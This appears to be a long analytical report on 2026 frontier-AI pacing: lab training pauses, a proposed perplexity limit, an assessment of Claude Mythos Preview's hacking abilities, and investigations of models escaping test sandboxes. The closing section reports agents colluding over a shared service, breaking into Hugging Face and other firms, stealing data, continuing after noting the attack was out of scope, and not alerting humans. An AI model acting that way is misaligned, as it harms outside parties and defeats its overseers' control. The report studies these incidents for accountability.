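| August 18 | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and moved resources to safety |
| September 12 | Anthropic | Committed itself to admitting embedded evaluators |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
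| September 28 | OpenAI | Published guidelines for the safety documents it wants before continuing certain training runs |
| November 18 | OpenAI | Described stricter containment, including training without live internet access |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model and a 14-day wait before new models work on capabilities research; put general release of new frontier models on hold until its misuse filters improve |

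OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face hack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described the move as a pause in frontier training, though Axios reported in August that it covered only part of the reinforcement learning.

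The September pause was broader: OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had said in August that one of its aims was to secure its research environments, so the new breach suggests that its work then was not enough.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff can also order a halt, which cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. It also requires a review before staff start using a research model and another before release.

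These rules directly address the criticism from LeCun and Huang, who blamed the escapes on bad engineering. Keeping training offline probably protects the public more than the halt does, since an agent with a connection could send many requests in 35 seconds. OpenAI also did roughly what Huang said a lab should do when containment fails, though Huang was talking about closing down and OpenAI stopped for only 11 days. The rules do less to address Hinton's worry, because an agent leaves the sandbox once customers start using it.

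OpenAI's guidelines for safety documents cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of incidents in which a model was misaligned. They bring the company closer to the engineering practice that Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the labs of abandoning, because they require a written argument before a training run continues. But OpenAI still decides whether the argument is good enough, and no public body has set a level of risk that the company must stay below.

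Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to demand better alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had at the time. Amodei adds that no incident prompted the delay. A commenter under the post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

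In February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training when its security fell short, but nine months later it delayed training because it wanted better security. This partly answers GovAI's doubt about whether Anthropic would ever pause, and paddo's complaint that Amodei's agreement with Coxon had changed nothing. But Anthropic chose the higher standard itself and can decide for itself that it has met it. Its policy doesn't require it to delay again, and next time a rival might be closer or its investors less patient.

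The 14-day wait addresses a different danger. A lab's researchers can put a stronger model to work on the next one as soon as they have it, before anyone has had much time to find out how it behaves. Anthropic will now wait two weeks before using each new frontier model this way. Benton and the employees who spoke to Mills worried about what happens inside the labs, and most earlier safeguards applied only at release. But Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment, and Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays Reuters' observation that it is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

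Holding back general releases limits misuse, but it has the same drawbacks as keeping models for internal use.

Senior people at the other three large labs have endorsed the idea of pacing. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July letter, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Google's vice-president for AI safety, Anca Dragan. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recounts that Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, quickly backed Amodei's September essay and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously. These endorsements fall short of a pause. The July letter's signatories ask the government to act, but their employers remain free to continue, so a lab that paused in the autumn could not rely on the letter to hold back Google, Meta or xAI.

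### How much time the pauses bought

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how long Anthropic's measures would delay dangerous capabilities. It uses a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research to compare when AI reaches certain milestones with and without a given policy. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the model produces a wide range of possible delays, and the published figure is the median.

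The median for the six-week training delay was two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect, but that the delay matters less than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic kept to it.

A six-week delay in starting a training run may delay its completion by only a few days, because research continues in the meantime. Suppose the run would take four months, but during the delay researchers find a way to train the same model with a quarter less computing power. The run then takes three months and finishes less than two weeks late. The researchers can also spend the six weeks on reinforcement learning or on experiments for later models.

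The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model because it recurs with each new generation of AI. If it applied for the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to an AI model, would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

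Nobody has observed AI research automating itself, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The ranking is more believable because it depends mainly on whether a measure happens once or repeatedly and whether research continues in the meantime. A forecaster who expected slower automation would estimate different delays but would probably still rank a recurring wait above a single late start.

The estimate also doesn't measure whether the delay achieves the purpose Anthropic gave for it. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if it arrives no later than it otherwise would have. The estimate of two or three days counts heavily against the delay only if someone presents the delay as a way to give society time to prepare.

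The cost of the pauses to the companies is harder to estimate. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. The cost may have been lower than usual that month, because a company short of computing power can use some of the chips freed from training to serve its customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

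Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. That is hard to reconcile with a delay of two or three days in capabilities, although Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales from a late product even if its research hardly slowed. Investors were not alarmed, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, perhaps for other reasons. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* had already pointed out in September that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the company's stock market launch. Postponing the launch would not by itself have made any model safer, but it would have let Anthropic decide how fast to go without new shareholders who had a stake in its growth.

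All this makes the pauses weaker evidence of sincerity than the companies suggest. It also weakens the argument from competition, at least for short pauses, because two of the leading labs stopped important work without any agreement. If stopping set them back only modestly, they could do it more often.

### A limit measured by perplexity

Competition would matter less if the labs stopped at the same point, and in November OpenAI proposed a way to define that point. Pachocki published the idea on November 22, and Altman and Brockman took it up on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing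 each one. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

Their metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model has to predict the next three tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) in a line of code, and gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%. Their product is 1/16, and because there are three tokens, the perplexity is the cube root of 16, or about 2.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is about 0.92.

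OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training, so they can't score well by memorising the answers. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76. Over that range, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50%.

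He likes the measure partly because of these seemingly small steps. New abilities tend to appear as the loss falls, even when nobody has predicted them or written a test for them, so a limit on loss could stop a lab before it reached an ability it didn't know to look for. The measure also works whether people or AI systems did the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers limiting loss to limiting computing power, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

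Pachocki proposes that labs not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a definite milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He expects the monitors that read a model's written reasoning to become less reliable, and one candidate for the milestone is a replacement for them. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman leave open where to set the first limit, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a lab that went past it.

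In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on December 4 and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. But he sees three drawbacks. Loss measures a model after pretraining, so it misses what reinforcement learning adds. A lab can change its loss by changing its training data or the format of the test. And a lab that has reached the limit will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous path. A model trained by reward can learn to cheat to get it, as the employees who spoke to Mills described.

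His figures support the first point well. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

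But these models date from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining was improving slowly. Mowshowitz observes that the company's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (apart from GPT-4.5), so most of its progress then came from later stages of training. The loss has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit that would have achieved little in 2024 might slow the labs considerably now. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is partly an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out.

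In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models would still improve under a limit on perplexity. He compared open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity and found that their scores on a general capability index still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. He is not sure that closed models behave similarly, but if they do, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress, so labs would need about two years to make the gains they now make in one. That delay is far longer than any achieved by the 2026 pauses, though labs that could improve their models only through reinforcement learning would probably get better at it.

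Perplexity is also hard to compare across labs. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models each give the same sentence a probability of 1/16. If one splits the sentence into two tokens, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into four, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the sentence no better. Measuring perplexity per character instead of per token would remove this difference. But each lab also tests its models on its own private code, which may be easier or harder to predict than another lab's, so Kaplan says only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

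An independent body could write a secret test and run it on every lab's models, so the scores would be comparable. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Combining them would make the limit harder to cheat, but the labs would have more numbers to argue about before they agreed to stop.

### What the labs want from governments

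A common limit would still depend on every lab respecting it voluntarily. Both companies say that governments have to be involved, but they also complain that governments are slow. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. By this account, the labs write their own rules because AI develops faster than governments can legislate.

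How far that excuses them depends on which laws they ask for. Amodei's outline in November was much stronger than the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in October. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations to test the model. The government could block commercial releases, as well as internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He also thinks federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

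These proposals meet most of Hashim's and Calvin's objections to the draft, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees with the parts about state law and liability. But the proposals are an outline in an essay, which is easier to write than a bill. Anthropic's critics will be able to compare the outline with the revised text the company promised.

The White House pushed back against Amodei's September essay, but by the end of November the labs had agreed to establish safety standards and best practices under a White House accord on superintelligence. By then, the United States had also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

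Whether an American slowdown would be enough on its own depends on how long it has to last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help a great deal, but he puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. On his figures, the United States would fall behind if it took that much time without also slowing China. He hopes to slow China with tighter export controls on chips, which would lengthen the American lead.

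Lifland thinks people need many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, more than any chip policy could provide, so he considers an agreement with China nearly essential. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Although he made this promise in an essay, it is firmer than the one in Anthropic's policy, under which the company would only strongly consider pausing.

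## Was Claude Mythos Preview as dangerous as Anthropic said?

A pause or a restricted release protects people only if the lab is right about what its model can do. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, is a good case to check because outside testers and hundreds of software projects have since seen its work. Arguments about it often confuse four questions: whether its abilities were real, whether they were new, whether withholding it reduced harm, and whether Anthropic described the evidence fairly.

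### The announcement and the restricted release

On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers to have similar models soon, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

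Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it to search for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage. It promised to report publicly within 90 days and published its first update after 45 days.

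Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Under its original procedure, professional reviewers checked each finding before Anthropic told the maintainers. The maintainers then normally had 90 days to fix the flaw before Anthropic published the details.

The evidence came out the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which described a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. But more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so Anthropic kept their details secret.

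For some of the secret flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the document in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a hash doesn't prove that the document describes a real flaw. So in April, outsiders had a few impressive examples and a very large number that they had to take on trust.

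### Whether the flaws were real

Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who accuses the labs of abandoning her field's standards, objected that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates or comparison with existing automated tools. She added, in remarks reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, that withholding the model made it harder for independent experts to validate Anthropic's claims.

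A false-positive rate is the share of sound code that a tool wrongly flags. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections of code, 100 of them contain a serious flaw, and a tool finds 90 of those. If the tool also flags 1% of the 9,900 sound sections, it produces 99 false alarms, and nearly half of its 189 reports are correct. If it flags 10% of them, it produces 990 false alarms, and one report in twelve is correct. The tool's maker could truthfully say it found 90 serious flaws in either case, but a maintainer who spends an hour on each report would need 189 hours in the first case and 1,080 in the second.

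Anthropic's April evidence didn't show which case was closer to the truth. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* complained that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just those 198 reviews. A bigger problem than the sample's size is that Anthropic sent the most severe findings for review first, so the sample wasn't random. If it had been, chance would usually have moved the result by only four or five percentage points. Agreement on severity also doesn't show how many findings were false alarms.

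Anthropic later published better figures in its first Glasswing update in May and on its public dashboard of findings in open-source software. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has checked Anthropic's numbers in a series of posts, including *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

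| Date (2026) | Who checked, and what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Mostly outside security firms: 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical | 90.6% were real; 62.4% were real and also high or critical |
| September | Maintainers: findings that both they and Claude had rated | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical; maintainers rated 51.3% that way |
| November | Outside security firms: 6,376 findings of all severities | 94.2% were real |
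| November | Maintainers of curl: 34 reports from Anthropic's new scanning service | 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were of low severity, 9 awaited assessment |

The outside firms' figures largely resolve Khlaaf's first objection. A tool whose reports describe real bugs nine times out of ten is far better than either tool in the example. But the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates that Anthropic's models had produced by November. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The later figures cover other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

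The severity ratings were less reliable. In the May review, more than a third of the findings that the model had rated high or critical were either not real or less serious. Even so, if the rest were like the ones the firms checked, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings rated high or critical by then deserved that rating. Anthropic's claim of thousands was therefore probably true, but its model's severity ratings were too high on average.

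The best-known account from a maintainer is less flattering. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool installed in billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says that someone with access to the model scanned curl's code for him and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his team concluded that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. He called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing".

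However, curl is an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in its code over the previous eight to ten months, so there was less left to find. Stenberg also praised the report's descriptions of about twenty further bugs, which contained barely any false positives. He warned that projects that had never used such tools would probably find many flaws once they did.

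Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Both results appear in Anthropic's update, and companies with disappointing results had less reason to publicise them. But Mozilla had to fix the flaws in its own browser, so its number is hard to dismiss as advertising.

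### Turning a flaw into an attack

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to use it. Many flaws are too minor or too awkward to exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to build exploits, and that this was one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

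In one of Anthropic's experiments, Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. This is a large improvement under the same conditions. However, according to a footnote, the researchers ran the test without the browser's sandbox and other protections, so the exploits would not necessarily have worked on an ordinary user's computer.

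The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own trials. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

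The simulated company had no staff defending it, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's word shows that the ability was real. But nobody has publicly shown that Mythos Preview could defeat a competent security team. Ideally, a company warning of severe harm to national security would be able to show this.

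### How much of this was new

The sceptics' main evidence was a test by the security company AISLE of small, cheap models on isolated pieces of code. Its researcher Stanislav Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models, most of them open-weight, spotted one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised most prominently. One of these models cost only $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight fully explained it.

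At a reader's suggestion, Fort also gave each of six models the repaired version of the first piece of code three times. In 12 of the 18 attempts, the model reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. Khlaaf had raised this problem about Mythos. A model that flags almost everything will flag the real flaws too, so finding them proves little unless the model can also recognise sound code.

The models also had far less to search than Mythos did, because AISLE gave them the one faulty function. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that AISLE told them where to look and gave them hints. It lists Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, among the people who cited AISLE's results.

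Fort had said that his experiments did not show open models finding and exploiting such flaws from start to finish. In a LessWrong comment on the same essay, he argued that AISLE's full system, as opposed to these small tests, matches and sometimes surpasses Mythos at finding unknown flaws in heavily checked software. AISLE sells that system, but Stenberg partly supports Fort, since AISLE's tool was one of several that led to curl's earlier fixes. Carlini and colleagues had themselves written in April that Opus 4.6, already on general sale, found high- and critical-severity flaws almost everywhere they looked.

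In June, the research organisation Epoch AI weighed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which gives separate answers for finding flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The trend would otherwise have reached that score around November.

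OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. Some people had said it was about equal to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributed the confusion to testers having used two versions of Mythos Preview. The weaker one, an early snapshot, was close to GPT-5.5. The stronger one, which Glasswing members received, later finished a second AISI simulation in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed.

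Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded high and critical flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on finding flaws had also jumped, partly because of Anthropic's free credits. A company that finds 10 flaws for $1 million with an old model and 30 for $3 million with a new one has found three times as many flaws, but has no evidence that the new model is better.

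Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered. The later severity figures cast some doubt on its advantage in judging flaws.

### What the head start achieved

Withholding a model reduces harm if defenders use the delay to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find with a similar model. This worked best where a company could repair its own software, as Mozilla did. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft expected its number of new patches to "continue trending larger for some time".

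Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public records leave out flaws that partners find and quietly fix in their own products. Criticism based on those records therefore covers only part of the project, though perhaps the part where help was most needed.

Open-source projects have made slower progress. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger on November 2. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 were with maintainers but not marked as fixed. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger since early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total.

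Those figures make the project look worse than it was. Anthropic's dashboard separately counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That count rose from 421 in September, according to Garrity's own post that month, to 629 in November. By this measure, maintainers had fixed about 208 more flaws, not 15.

Even the larger count of fixes is low, at about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The share was 6% in May, when Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, recorded 97 fixes for 1,596 reports. Many of the later reports may also be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an outside check.

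Most of the delay arises because a model can produce findings faster than people can check them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl was getting more than one security report a day from all sources, twice the rate of 2025. He spent almost all his working time on the reports and thought he might have to cut his hours.

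Anthropic's new scanning service moves more of the checking to maintainers who sign up. Stenberg joined willingly because the reports improve curl, but in *curl on OSS-Scanner* he calls the severity of the findings "trivial" and says he may reconsider if this continues. Maintainers who spend a day on trivial reports have less time for serious flaws, so a project meant to help defenders can also hinder them.

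The head start was also short. On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. In June it released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Epoch AI considered Mythos 5 modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. It is fair to ask why Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release in April but released a stronger model in June.

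Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards. When it released the successors, it judged their cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. If that was right, the June release is consistent with the April warning, because a model that refuses to help attackers is less dangerous than an equally capable one without those safeguards. But most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by late May were still unfixed, so maintainers depended on the safeguards working.

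Garrity finds the "danger narrative" unconvincing. By November 9 he had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, out of 93,450 published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442. That is good reason to doubt that most of these flaws were urgent. But it is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model in April, because criminals with Mythos would have searched for flaws themselves and not reported them. A successful head start for defenders would also have kept the number of attacks low.

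Withholding the model probably prevented some harm to users of browsers and other products whose makers fixed flaws quickly. It did much less for open-source projects that lacked the staff to keep up. Nobody can measure how much harm it prevented, because there is no way to observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone.

### Whether the announcement was fair

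Anthropic's main announcement stated as fact that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws. In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues made a similar claim but added that they were "unable to state with certainty" that the unreviewed flaws were that serious, a caveat missing from the announcement. They also expected models like this to help defenders more than attackers in the long run.

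Anthropic also claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Later evidence strongly supports the claim about exploits, but the size of the advance in finding flaws is still unclear. Khlaaf's complaint about the missing comparison was also fair, since Anthropic compared Mythos mainly with its own earlier models. With results from rival tools, readers could have seen how much defenders could already do without access to Mythos.

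But the charge that Anthropic invented the danger is wrong. AISI's trials confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out long attacks that earlier models could not finish, whereas tests done after OpenAI held back GPT-2 gave little support to OpenAI's fears. Anthropic also later published the severity ratings and withdrawn findings that critics now use against it. A more accurate announcement would have said that Mythos Preview had flagged thousands of possible flaws as serious, that reviewers had checked 198 reports, and that the model's clearest advance was in building exploits.

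## What the escapes from test environments show

In 2026, models from four labs broke into real companies' computer systems during tests. The labs or their contractors had given the models hacking exercises, and the models attacked targets outside those exercises. LeCun and Huang blame bad engineering, while Anthropic eventually judged that its own models had been misaligned. Investigators have since published enough detail to check both explanations.

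### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On July 7, OpenAI began running a hacking test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and was told it would fail if it used any other route. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they could all install software through a shared internal service. Some found they could leave one another messages there, and on July 8 agents used a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet.

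METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. According to OpenAI, between July 11 and 13 the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

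Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 19 OpenAI received an alert about odd activity in its research systems. Its staff traced the activity to agents, found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and realised on July 20 that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about it on July 21.

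### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three break-ins found in that search. The company found a fourth in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and disclosed it in September. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

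All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration left the exercises, all built by the same outside firm, connected to the internet.

| Model | How it described its surroundings | What it did to outsiders | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
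| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | A replica of the whole internet | Broke into one unrelated system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
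| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Machines belonging to the exercise | Took administrator control of a system and read one person's private information | It used up its budget |

Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during an exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model was not supposed to be online. It stopped when it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly retrieved no information. Google confirmed the break-ins on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* uncovered them.

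Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had broken into another company during testing, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, attributes the model's internet access to a mistake by Meta's testing partner.

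Irregular told Sabin that the security issues behind the Gemini case had also led to incidents with other labs' models. Since one firm's mistakes explain several of these cases, they are weaker evidence about engineering across the industry than separate failures at each lab would be. However, a source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so the labs share the blame.

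### Did the agents do as they were told?

If careless engineering fully explains the escapes, we would expect the agents to have been following their instructions as they understood them, and ordinary isolation to have been enough to prevent harm. If the agents were misaligned, we would expect some of them to have carried on when they knew, or had good reason to suspect, that they had gone outside the task. We would also expect their behaviour to depend on how the labs had trained them.

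LeCun's claim that the agents did as they were asked is wrong about the Hugging Face attack. METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and found none that had concluded it was an intended part of the task. One agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but also that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. It decided, "We should continue." Of the 533 agents that were already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had thought of alerting a human. It found at most six, and none of them alerted anyone.

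METR had to rely on an OpenAI model to read most of the transcripts and could check only some of its work by hand. METR worried that the model judged the agents too charitably. Such an error would make the agents look better than they were, so it does not help LeCun's case.

His description fits Anthropic's incidents better. None of the prompts listed which systems were off limits, and Claude kept describing the internet as simulated or as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic accepted this explanation and said the incidents were closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement in September, after experiments suggested that Mythos 5 had discounted signs that its surroundings were real.

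In one experiment, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies rated 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of real systems in the results of only 1% of its actions.

The researchers then replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as before. The model always abandoned its original route only when a message stated plainly that the host was live on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

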